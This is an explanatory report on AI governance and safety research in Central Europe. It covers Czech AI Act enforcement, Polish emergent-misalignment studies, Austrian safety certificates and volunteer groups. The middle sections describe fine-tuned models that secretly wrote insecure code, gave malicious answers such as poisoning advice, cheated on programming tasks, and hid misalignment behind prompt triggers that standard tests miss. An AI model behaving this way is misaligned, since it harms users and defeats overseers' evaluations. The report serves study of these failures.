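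The strategy sets goals, but most of the binding rules come from the EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. Each country has to decide who will enforce it. The Czech government approved a plan for this on 28 May 2025, according to the Czech Standardization Agency (ČAS) press release *Vláda schválila klíčový dokument pro rozvoj i bezpečnost AI v Česku* (2025). Under the plan, the Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ) would supervise the market. A second office would approve the organisations that certify high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, assesses visa requests or helps in robotic surgery. ČAS would run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new AI products under official supervision.

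The plan still has no law behind it. EU countries had to name their supervisors by 2 August 2025, and the Czech Republic missed the deadline. The government that approved the plan lost power later that year. Its successor, under Andrej Babiš, took over the bill and approved it on 9 November 2026, but the Chamber of Deputies has not yet passed it. Brejlová reports in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák* that ČTÚ has run a department for AI supervision since September, so its staff are preparing to use powers they don't yet have.

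Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026) describes two agencies' objections on the eve of the cabinet's vote. The data protection office questioned its role and said it wouldn't get enough money for it. The cyber security agency, which had helped write questions for OPTIONS, wanted to give opinions only on matters under its own regulations. The ministry expected the law to cost 207 million crowns from 2026 to 2028 and ČTÚ to need at least 24 full-time posts. That is about 69 million crowns a year for supervision, or roughly a twentieth of what the state was spending on AI research.

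Lukáš Kačena became the government's commissioner for AI in January 2026. *AI jako priorita vlády* ("AI as a government priority"), his slides from that March, set out a vision of the country as the AI centre of Central Europe (Kačena, 2026). He wanted easier visas for skilled people, support for start-ups, more AI in companies and public offices, and little bureaucracy in applying the AI Act.

The cabinet also created a Government Council for AI, chaired by the prime minister, on the day it approved the bill. The members Brejlová names are academics and business people, including Michal Pěchouček, the rector of the Czech Technical University; Jan Hajič, who leads a project on European language models; and Klára Jelínková, a vice-president of Harvard. None are from ACS or Czech Priorities, though her list is incomplete. Kačena expects the council to tell the government how AI is developing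 abroad and how the country should respond. Its members can take proposals straight to him, to ministers or to the prime minister, so a researcher who wanted the government to think about advanced AI would probably do best to approach a council member first.

Industry already has such channels. The Standardization Agency signed a memorandum to work on the sandbox with the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, which represents companies. Brejlová reports in *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* that the association's chairman, Lukáš Benzl, also won a place on the forum that advises the European Commission on the AI Act.

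### Use more AI and regulate it less

Most Czech politicians who talk about AI seem to worry that the country will use too little of it. ODS, the conservative party that led the previous government and is now in opposition, put this most plainly in an April 2026 resolution of its shadow cabinet. It argued that countries that actively use AI will gain a decisive lead in the coming years, and that the Czech Republic must use the technology rather than primarily regulate it (ODS, 2026). The party wants the AI Act in a minimal form, with no national additions. It also wants shared AI infrastructure for public offices, and pilot projects in building permits, taxes, social benefits and health care within a year.

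The government hardly disagrees, and ODS mainly accuses it of being slow. In its leaflet *AI Act v ČR*, the telecommunications office (ČTÚ) promises "absolutely no gold plating", meaning no extra national requirements. Under the bill, the office can ask a company that breaks a rule to put things right, and will not start proceedings if it does (MPO, 2026). Kačena has also been preparing shared AI tools for public offices (Domácí Politika, *Kačena chce úřadům dát společné nástroje pro umělou inteligenci*, 2026).

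There is a good case for this position, because no Czech company trains the most capable models and stricter Czech rules would mostly burden firms that use other companies' systems. ODS would keep supervision, and asks that ČTÚ and the other supervisors have what they need to do the job professionally. Someone who fears a sudden AI takeover could accept nearly all of the resolution, because rules on sorting job applications would do nothing to prevent a takeover.

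ODS wants an "agentic" public administration that uses AI agents, and proposes to measure success by shorter waiting times and less paperwork within two years. This should particularly trouble anyone who fears gradual disempowerment, because an office could meet both targets while its staff lost the ability to check or reverse the system's decisions. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are among the few laws that address this risk, since they require that a person can oversee and override the system.

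The Czech state helped to delay those rules. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a postponement to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and visas, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Sedlák, in *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*, gives much of the credit to Jan Kavalírek, a former Czech AI commissioner. Kavalírek presented a proposal for a delay to the Council of the EU on 6 June 2025 and gradually won over other countries. He argued that companies shouldn't risk penalties for duties that nobody was ready to fulfil, and said the result showed that Czechs can influence European policy if they have a clear vision and pursue it.

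Kavalírek is the only person Sedlák quotes, so the account may overstate his role. The Czech government had also been pushing in this direction for years. According to i-star.cz, it tried to narrow the act's definition of AI and shorten the list of high-risk systems during its 2022 presidency of the Council. Other states at first rejected its idea of a two-year delay, and something besides Czech persistence must have changed their minds. Even so, the episode suggests that a small country can have some say over AI. The Czech Republic has a vote on EU rules, and one official with a specific request and a year to work on it seems to have made a difference. A campaign for stricter rules would be harder, because companies had good reason to welcome a delay.

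### Does advanced AI appear in the documents?

Hardly at all. The table shows which dangers the main Czech documents deal with.

| Document | Dangers |
|---|---|
| Summary of the national strategy, 2024 | Cyberattacks on AI systems, misuse, insecure supply chains, digital exclusion |
| Press release on the AI Act plan, May 2025 | High-risk uses that are unsafe or unethical |
| Kačena's slides, March 2026 | Dependence on foreign technology, talent moving abroad |
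| ODS resolution, April 2026 | Falling behind other countries, lack of domestic computing power |

None of them mentions people losing control of advanced AI, whether suddenly or gradually. One bullet point in Kačena's slides reads "the question of *bezpečnost*", but the Czech word means both safety and security, and the bullet point appears under the heading of geopolitics. In his foreword to the strategy, the then prime minister Petr Fiala wrote that the country must be fully aware of AI's power and potential risks, a phrase that could cover many kinds of risk.

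The incidents of summer 2026 don't seem to have changed the state's priorities much. When its AI Committee of officials and outside experts met on 1 December, the topics included the new council, plans for a very large computing centre, AI in public administration and schools, effects on the labour market, and support programmes for companies (MPO 2026). The item closest to advanced AI was the work of the European Commission's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can warn the Commission about dangerous general-purpose models.

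This omission is understandable because the Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, so a Czech supervisor has little to do with them. That reason doesn't apply to the labour market, where the state has noticed the change that worries Kulveit and his co-authors but treats it as a different problem. The strategy's goals are flexible working rules, new skills and help for people who can't keep up with digital tools. These would help a clerk whose job disappears to find another, but they don't address what happens to citizens' influence if the state needs far fewer clerks.

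Czech Priorities' experience suggests a way to raise AI safety with ministers without first convincing them that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Ministry of Labour could ask forecasters what share of decisions on social benefits a computer will make by the end of 2028 without an official reading the case, and how many of those decisions officials will later overturn. Both questions would resolve soon enough to calculate Brier scores for the forecasts, and the forecasts would inform work the government already plans to do.

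## What Poland, Austria, Slovakia and Hungary contribute

Researchers in the countries around the Czech Republic mostly study single AI systems, while ACS is interested in systems that combine people and machines. Researchers in Poland contributed to the region's best-known experiment, in which a little training on bad code worsened a chatbot's answers on unrelated subjects. Computer scientists in Austria have developed ways to prove that an AI system trained to steer a robot or vehicle will very probably avoid danger. Slovakia and Hungary have done less, and most of their work is on disinformation or courses for newcomers.

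### How insecure code spoiled a chatbot

Jan Betley works for Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. His wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, is a computer scientist at Warsaw University of Technology. Truthful AI had been testing how well language models can describe themselves. Its researchers trained one model on examples of people choosing risky bets, and it then described itself as risk-seeking, although the word "risk" never appeared in the examples. Next they trained a model to write code that hackers could exploit. When they asked for ratings from 1 to 100, it rated the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40.

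According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Sztyber-Betley suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but its answers to harmless questions included a claim that AI should enslave people and advice that someone tired of their husband bake him muffins with antifreeze.

The researchers first described the effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, added further experiments. For the original test, the researchers prepared 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model some extra training on these examples. On new programming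 tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did.

They then asked it eight selected questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. On a larger set of questions the rate was 5.9%, so the 20% figure doesn't represent everyday use. More capable models were more vulnerable. The effect was nearly absent in GPT-4o mini but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1.

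Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause. Models that received the same amount of training on secure code did not become misaligned, so extra training alone was not the cause. Models also stayed well behaved if they learned from the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. This suggested that the code itself was not the cause either. The last group, trained to stop refusing harmful requests, helped with such requests but rarely gave malicious answers to innocent questions, while the insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent mattered, because an assistant that secretly sabotages its user seems malicious and the model generalised from that.

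Training data without code can also cause misalignment. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. Many of the numbers it produced had bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers then removed the instruction and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of these sequences. That copy became misaligned, most clearly when they phrased their questions like the number tasks.

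### Why a narrow lesson spreads

In Science in Poland's interview *Advanced AI models can develop hidden ‘toxic’ behaviour, researcher warns*, Sztyber-Betley hypothesised that training on one kind of bad behaviour may strengthen villainous traits a language model already has. Models first learn from vast amounts of internet text, which is full of villains, and only later learn how a polite assistant behaves. Researchers at OpenAI found some support for her hypothesis in a model whose internal "toxic persona" became more active after training on insecure code. The hypothesis also fits Kulveit's description of a chatbot as a character that sits on top of a general ability to predict text.

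One of her team's later experiments shows that the change isn't always towards evil. The researchers trained a model on bird names from *Birds of America*, a nineteenth-century book with outdated vocabulary. The model then answered other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century. It named the telegraph as a recent invention and answered "absolutely not" when they asked if women could vote in Texas.

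*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for the persona explanation. Nadaf gave a model the same text under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The text was identical, so any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences formed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects, including code. When Nadaf blocked this pattern during training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been trained on bad advice produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

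These numbers are impressive, but they come from a single model of moderate size. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so a developer could not use the method in its current form to keep a narrow skill while avoiding the broad damage. The result does not show whether the two can be separated.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the trained model gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the bad training examples. They measured the closeness of 822 prompts in the original model's internal representation, before the bad training. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. A model simply instructed to act evil is about as bad on distant subjects as on near ones, so they reject the idea that bad training turns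 the model into a villain.

The form of the examples mattered as well. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. They also took the pattern that seemed to cause misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model worse.

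The two accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest, because a bad character could exist inside the model and still appear mainly when a prompt resembles the training that strengthened it. Li and colleagues' evidence is stronger against a complete change of character than against a partial one. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that supporters of each explanation have used different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another.

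They also object to describing the effect with one number. Their benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. In tests of eight models and 13 training datasets, models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment behaved badly in different ways. Two models that score 20% may therefore need different safeguards, since one might lie to its users and the other give them dangerous advice.

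### Repairs that hide the damage

Jan Dubiński of Warsaw University of Technology and NASK, a Polish state research institute, has studied whether developers can repair such models. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that three popular remedies can make a model look safe while leaving the problem in place.

One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

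The researchers saw a larger effect with insecure code. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after training on different mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. For the last column, they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code.

| Insecure code in the training data | Ordinary questions | Questions in code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
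| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

A tester who asked only the ordinary questions would approve both models. Another remedy, training on good examples after the bad ones, had the same weakness. Even after 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt looked like a programming task.

The last remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a sentence to the training examples saying that the bad behaviour is allowed. The examples then give the model less evidence that the assistant is malicious. Anthropic has used this in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues found that similar sentences can later trigger the misalignment, even if they mean the opposite. The remedies still often removed the misalignment from ordinary conversations and reduced it elsewhere, but a developer whose tests find no misalignment may wrongly conclude that it is gone.

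The study also weakens one of the original comparisons. Models trained on insecure code written for teaching purposes had seemed unharmed, but GPT-4.1 trained in this way gave many misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned education. Nadaf's smaller models showed no benefit from the teaching version, with 4.5% to 8% of their answers misaligned after training on it, against 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the plain insecure code. The assistant's apparent intent probably matters, but it seems to determine where misalignment appears as much as whether it exists.

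All these researchers deliberately trained their models badly, and Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Sztyber-Betley finds a result from Anthropic more disturbing. In the environments the company normally uses for training, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks that were too hard for it, and then became misaligned in unrelated situations, much as the models in the earlier experiment had.

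### How much of this is Polish?

Science in Poland's headline, *Narrow AI tuning can trigger harmful behavior, Warsaw study finds*, overstates the city's role. Only one of the *Nature* paper's nine authors, Sztyber-Betley, worked in Warsaw. The others were in Berkeley, London, Toronto and Stanford, or had no affiliation. One of them, Martín Soto of the UK's AI Security Institute, appears to be the PIBBSS fellow who spent part of 2023 in Prague. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, supervised the project. Betley and Evans had a grant from the American foundation Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI provided computing credits.

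The paper credits the initial finding to Betley and Sztyber-Betley, so the Warsaw contribution was not minor. It came from a researcher who worked with a group abroad rather than from a Polish safety laboratory, though that may be changing. *Conditional misalignment* has five authors, two of whom work at Warsaw University of Technology, and Sztyber-Betley now belongs to a new research centre there.

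The Centre for Credible AI opened in June 2025 under Przemysław Biecek, a professor at the university's Faculty of Mathematics and Information Science. The Foundation for Polish Science awarded it almost 30 million zlotys (about €7 million) from European funds for 2025 to 2029 (*Centre for Credible AI*, 2025). Its researchers develop ways to verify AI models and explain their decisions, particularly by analysing what happens inside them. Much of this work is for uses such as medical imaging. The same methods could help find a hidden persona in a language model, but the centre's mandate covers more than the dangers that worry people in Prague.

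### AI safety in Polish

NASK specialises in cybersecurity and has experience with harmful content online. According to the OECD, it announced in December 2024 that its AI division would become a research centre for AI security. NASK staff also helped make PLLuM, a family of Polish language models. The centre's director, Szymon Łukasik, says in NASK's *Polish language model PLLuM is available* that a team including programmers and lawyers checked the model's answers, for example to make sure it would not explain how to build a bomb.

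This work addresses a shortage of safety tests in languages other than English, which the largest AI companies have less reason to fill. *PLLuM* (2025) compares how often models give unsafe answers to the same kinds of harmful request in English and in Polish. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, unsafe answers were so much more common in Polish that an English test would substantially underestimate the risk to Polish users.

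*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Polish test for the filters that companies place around a chatbot to catch unsafe text. People labelled the examples by hand, and the researchers then altered some to make them harder to recognise. They trained and compared three filters, based on Meta's LlamaGuard, on PLLuM and on HerBERT, an older and much smaller Polish model. The HerBERT filter did best, especially on the altered examples. A country without a leading AI company can therefore do useful safety work in its own language at fairly low cost. The test covers harmful content, though, and a filter of this kind would not detect a model sabotaging its user's code.

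On 23 October 2026, OpenAI and NASK, a Polish state institute, signed an agreement to explore joint research on AI safety and security. The plans include ways to assess advanced systems and find their weaknesses, but EconoTimes' *Poland’s NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed no budget, timetable or first projects. The agreement could give NASK a working relationship with a leading developer, which nobody in the Czech government seems to have.

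Poland is also ahead of the Czech Republic in enforcing the EU's AI Act. Its rules on complaints, inspections and penalties took effect on 28 October 2026, according to Poland 24's *Poland's new AI enforcement powers take effect* (2026). A new Commission for the Development and Security of AI already accepts complaints and requests for individual opinions, while the Czech bill is still in parliament. According to Nauka w Polsce's *Szefowa Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026), the commission's chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, said that most Polish companies don't understand the rules and that this is partly not their fault. Explaining the rules is one of the commission's tasks, so much of its early work will probably be about ordinary compliance.

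### Volunteers in four cities

Poland's community group is younger than Prague's organisations and has much less money. In 2023, the Polish effective altruism association had two online AI safety groups, one technical and one on governance. Two of its members, Marcel Windys and Jakub Nowak, later set up a separate chat workspace called AI Safety Poland. Jakub Kryś, a researcher in London, joined them and began advising Poles who wanted to enter the field. Patryk Wielopolski, who now works for the training programme MATS, brought contacts at Polish universities.

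In the first quarter of 2026 the group held meetups with talks in Warsaw, Poznań, Kraków and Wrocław. The smallest, at NASK in Warsaw, drew just over 35 people because the room was too small for the 90 who were interested. About 160 people came to the Wrocław meetup, mostly students, researchers and people from the IT industry. Sztyber-Betley spoke in Warsaw about new ways to corrupt language models, and a developer of Bielik, another Polish language model, spoke in Kraków about its safety mechanisms. The organisers were volunteers, and their main grant was $4,800 for local events, according to AI Safety Poland (2026).

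The group plans to find talented people, persuade them that the risk from AI is high and neglected, and help them into the field, mostly through existing programmes abroad. Its organisers admit that nothing about this plan is specifically Polish. Their attendance figures show considerable interest but not how many people changed careers, and those who do may well leave Poland. The group planned a Warsaw AI Safety Day for almost 250 people on 24 October 2026, and by then its own foundation was the organiser.

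One Warsaw activist has recruited about 50 people for the group's chat workspace but considers the group "too afraid to discuss x-risks" (existential risks). In a progress report on Manifund's *Reach the university that trained close to 20% of OpenAI early employees*, the activist complains that the group focuses on subjects like explainable AI. The group's programme only partly supports this complaint. It included deepfakes and filters, but also a talk on governments' control of computing power and a webinar on the economics of AI that covered the probability of a catastrophe.

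The criticism applies better to the academic field around the group. A machine learning summer school in Kraków in June and July 2026 took AI safety and reliability as its theme. The speakers listed in *Call for Participation* (Kargın, 2026) were experts in privacy, explainable AI and the analysis of causes in cloud computing. In such settings "safety" usually means that a system is reliable and secure. People who fear a loss of control have to raise the subject themselves, but they reach an audience that would not come to an event about human extinction.

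### A proof that a machine will stay safe

Researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), just outside Vienna, try to prove how a system will behave rather than testing it many times. Thomas Henzinger and Krishnendu Chatterjee come from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They and their colleagues have extended this to controllers that learn from experience, such as a neural network that balances a pendulum or steers a drone.

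A learned controller works in a world with some randomness, such as gusts of wind, so the proof can only limit the probability of failure. The researchers do this with a certificate, which gives every possible state of the system a score. For a failure probability of at most 5%, the score must meet four conditions:

1. It is never negative.
2. It is at most 1 wherever the system may start.
3. It is at least 20 in every unsafe state.
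4. From any state, it does not rise on average in the next step.

Suppose q is the probability that the system has failed by some later time, and that we freeze the score of any run when it fails. The average score over all possible runs started at 1 or less and has not risen. Failed runs score at least 20 and the others at least zero, so the average is at least 20 × q. Since the average can't exceed 1, q is at most 1/20, or 5%. This holds however long we wait, so the chance that the system will ever fail is also at most 5%. For a limit of 1%, the score in unsafe states would have to be at least 100.

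For example, suppose a cart starts five metres from the edge of a cliff. Every second, the controller moves it a metre away from the edge with probability 2/3, or the wind pushes it a metre towards the edge with probability 1/3. The cart's score is 1 at the start, doubles with each metre towards the cliff, and halves with each metre away from it. After one second, the average score is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1, so it does not rise, and the same is true from every other position. Because the score starts at 1, does not rise on average, and would be 2⁵ = 32 at the edge, the probability that the cart falls is at most 1/32, or about 3%.

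Mathematicians have long known this inequality, and they call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale. Finding a suitable score for a complicated machine is harder. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) train a second neural network to learn it. Their certificate also guarantees that the system reaches a goal, by requiring the score to fall by some minimum amount on average at each step until the system arrives or the score reaches the danger level. The score can't go below zero, so it can't keep falling forever, and the system must eventually arrive, except in the small share of runs that the failure limit allows.

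A neural network can get the score wrong, so a separate program has to check it. The program checks a fine grid of states, since there are infinitely many in total. The method requires that the system and the networks change only gradually from one state to the next. If a quantity changes by at most 3 per metre, and every state is within a centimetre of a grid point, then a condition that holds at the grid points with 0.03 to spare holds everywhere between them. If the check fails at some states, the networks can be trained further on those states.

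Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three control tasks. It can train a controller from scratch, check an existing one, or improve one that fails the check. According to the paper, it was the first method to give such guarantees over unlimited time for this general class of systems with randomness.

Austria's contribution comes from a local but international research group. Žikelić, Henzinger and Chatterjee were at ISTA when the paper appeared, and Lechner was already elsewhere. The group works within academic computer science and doesn't depend on the networks that built the Prague cluster.

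### From pendulums to language models

Nobody can yet give a chatbot a certificate of this kind, partly because there are too many cases to check. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed, so a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points. A machine described by ten numbers would need 10²⁰ points, which would take more than 3,000 years to check at a billion per second. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Better methods can avoid checking every case, but for a chatbot they would have to skip nearly all of them.

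Faster computers would not solve the other difficulties. The proof needs a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to the machine. Physics provides one for a pendulum, but nobody has one for a chatbot, whose surroundings include its users and the internet. The proof also needs an exact list of unsafe states. An engineer can say where the cliff is, but nobody has a formula for harmful advice, and the researchers who trained a model on insecure code did not expect it to recommend expired medicine. A certificate is also valid only for the controller that the program checked, and the Warsaw experiments show that a small amount of further training can change a language model's behaviour in situations nobody thought to test.

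Certificates can still be useful around a language model. If a chatbot gives orders to a warehouse robot, for example, a certified controller could carry them out only while the robot stays in its permitted area. The robot would then be unlikely to drive into people even if the chatbot ordered it to. The certificate would not cover what the chatbot tells the warehouse staff.

Recent research has made the certificates more flexible. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), the original team and Abhinav Verma divided a long task into shorter ones, each with its own controller and guarantee. If a robot has to pass through three rooms and has at least a 98% chance of success in each, it has at least a 94% chance of completing the journey. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the method from separate steps to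 continuous movement, with examples that include a swinging pendulum. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), by Henzinger, Žikelić and others, covers requirements about what happens again and again, such as a robot having to keep returning to its charger forever without ever blocking the fire exit.

The newest paper, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (October 2026), is about checking a certificate while the system is running. This is useful because a proof made in advance may rest on a wrong description of the world. Suppose the wind at the cliff is stronger than the engineers assumed and pushes the cart towards the edge half of the time. The average score after one second is then 1.25 instead of 1, so the certificate is no longer valid, and the cart is certain to fall eventually. A monitor that recorded the scores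 could detect that they were rising too often and stop the cart in time. This part of the programme may have the best chance of helping with more complex AI, because detecting a broken assumption is easier than proving that it will hold.

Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna helped show how groups of AI agents can get stuck on an opinion. Like ACS, they are interested in collective behaviour, whereas the ISTA group has little in common with ACS except an interest in mathematics. Volunteers may well run an AI safety group in Vienna, but they do not seem to have published an account of its work like the one from Poland.

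### Slovakia and Hungary

The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies, Slovakia's main AI institute, is far larger than ACS but has different aims. Founded in Bratislava in 2020, the nonprofit had more than 50 researchers and engineers and over 35 industry partners by November 2024. *Horizon Europe project DisAI* (Šimko, 2024) describes the institute's vision as speeding up the economic transformation of Central Europe.

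KInIT's work closest to AI safety is on disinformation, much of it in European projects with partners abroad. One project, which ended in April 2025, worked on tools that follow false stories across languages. The tools detect whether a post supports or disputes a rumour and find earlier claims that match it, so that fact-checkers don't have to start again in each language. Another project developed AI tools for journalists. Such tools could help people keep some control over what they read and believe, which is one of the things Kulveit and his co-authors fear losing. But the projects address false information, while the Prague argument is that culture could drift away from human interests even if every statement were true. KInIT and the Institute of Philosophy also have a joint project on the philosophy of intelligent technologies, which runs until June 2027.

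There is little sign of an organised group in Slovakia working on the risks of advanced AI. Slovaks interested in the subject may go to Prague, Vienna or Budapest instead, since all three are within a few hours by train.

In Hungary, Gergő Gáspár founded Budapest AI Safety, which ran introductory courses and soon held a retreat for its members. One of the organisers later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had assumed a retreat needed at least one person with experience in technical research. Instead, they relied on three local people who had studied the subject for six to twelve months. These three could answer the participants' questions because most participants had only just finished a first course. The group concluded that flying in an expert would probably not have been worth the money. This is useful advice for other small groups, but only while their participants are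 beginners.

In early 2024 the group opened its courses to the whole country and became AI Safety Hungary. It offers technical and policy courses, career advice and a newsletter, whose list grew from about 140 to 530 contacts. AI Safety Hungary's *Growing together* reports that 68 people completed at least four sessions of an introductory course in the period it reviewed.

The Hungarians' most unusual contribution is Amplify, a marketing organisation they launched in September 2024. They had used paid social media advertising to attract applicants to their own courses, and they set up Amplify to do the same for others. By January 2025 it had supported about 40 organisations in AI safety and effective altruism.

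Research on language models in Hungary seems to take place mainly in universities. At the University of Szeged, researchers plan to study how language models represent the world internally. The university's *Mapping the mind of AI* gives the example of a model trained on real taxi journeys in Manhattan. It could plan good routes, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from it barely resembled Manhattan. Because it never learned where the streets are, such a model can pass every ordinary test and still fail badly when a street is closed.

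## Why the hub formed in Prague

People who want to spend a summer on AI safety in Central Europe usually go to Prague or a château nearby, even though Vienna has an institute devoted to complex systems and Bratislava has an AI institute several times the size of ACS. There are four plausible explanations: a few well-connected founders wanted to work at home, a university institute accepted unusual research, the city was practical, and early grants paid for events that made later ones easier. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the cities, so any explanation is an inference.

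### Founders who came home

Kulveit came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then one of the best-known centers for existential risk research, but he and Gavenčiak set up ACS at the Prague university they both already knew.

They also had friends in the international rationality community. Epistea's tentative list of mentors for its 2023 residency included Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR; Leech, who had helped announce ACS; and Douglas, who later co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". CFAR provisionally committed to paying for part of the programme.

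Some of these ties are much older than ACS. Kulveit's list of projects includes the European Summer Program on Rationality, a workshop for mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19. According to Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality — General Support*, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended $510,000 for the workshop over two years, having first supported it in May 2017. The workshop was not a Prague project, so the grant is evidence of a large funder's trust in the people involved rather than in the city.

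Poland's best-connected researchers seem to have taken a different route. Betley joined a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Kryś advised Polish newcomers from London. Their work has helped people in Warsaw, but it hasn't led to an organisation there like ACS or Epistea.

The weakness of this explanation is that every hub has founders, who are easy to credit afterwards. If Betley had started a successful research group in Warsaw in 2022, his return would now look like the obvious cause.

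### An institute that said yes

Because the Center for Theoretical Study has scholars from many fields, a group that wanted to study companies, minds and machines with the same mathematics fit in better there than it would have in an ordinary computer science department. But few of the Center's other scholars seem to have joined the work, so the Center probably helped mainly by accepting the group.

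Vienna could have offered ACS at least as good a home. One team at the Complexity Science Hub studies how neurons produce collective outcomes, how the shape of trees affects a forest, and how local fights add up to armed conflicts. The team regularly hosts students, interns and outside collaborators. ISTA has strong theoretical computer scientists. ACS would have fitted in at either place, so the lack of a suitable host can't be why Vienna has no equivalent.

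Local talent doesn't distinguish Prague either. Charles University is good at mathematics and computer science, but one Warsaw activist was raising money to reach students at a university said to have trained close to 20% of OpenAI's early employees. Even if that figure is too high, Warsaw had enough people who could do the work. Several of ACS's early collaborators, including Leech and Ammann, also did not come from Prague's universities.

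### Desks, beds and paperwork

All five cities are in the European Union, and Vienna, Bratislava and Budapest are about as central as Prague. Vienna is more expensive, but the cost of living is unlikely to have kept anyone out of Bratislava or Budapest.

Prague's main practical advantage was that people had already set up the facilities and support that researchers needed. Visitors could work at Fixed Point and stay next door for up to three weeks in a four-bedroom guesthouse. Epistea's staff had already run CFAR workshops and reunions, an effective altruism conference and dozens of smaller events. Researchers from abroad didn't have to find their own room, venue or accountant. None of the other four cities seems to have had anything similar for AI safety.

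The house and the revived Epistea date from 2022, four years after the first summer school, so they can't explain why the hub started, though they can help explain why it grew. Kulveit and Kotíková also created much of this infrastructure themselves, so it is partly a result of the founders' decision to work in Prague.

The house also depended on visitors. At the 2023 membership fee of 880 euros a month, 50 occupied desks would bring in 44,000 euros a month. The 20 or so people who worked full-time in or with Prague's organisations would have brought in 17,600 euros if each had rented a desk at full price. A community of that size can't easily support such a building unless people keep arriving from elsewhere or a donor covers the difference.

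Epistea has also handled paperwork for groups well beyond Prague. In the 2024 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Epistea received $774,000 for four projects, of which only $64,000 was for ACS. The largest share, $505,000, was for the AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI development. By the next round, that group and PIBBSS, another former client, were each receiving money through their own charity.

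The legal base in the EU may also matter less than it once did. In 2026, ACS's grant was assigned to an entity called Epistea US, probably because American donors find it simpler to give to an American organisation, though the fund's list doesn't give a reason.

### Who paid for it

The founders of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group wrote in 2022 that they were fully funded from the start. This is unusual for a young group, and it let them hire before they had published anything together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists how much it recommended for them each year. The fund's yearly totals up to 2025 come from a copy of its website on Longterm Wiki, and the 2026 total covers only the main round.

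| Year | For ACS | Of which matching | All the fund's grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $425,000 | none | $16 million |
| 2023 | $58,000 | none | $33 million |
| 2024 | $64,000 | none | $41 million |
| 2025 | $706,000 | $306,000 | $35 million |
| 2026 | $1,580,000 | $228,000 | $64 million |

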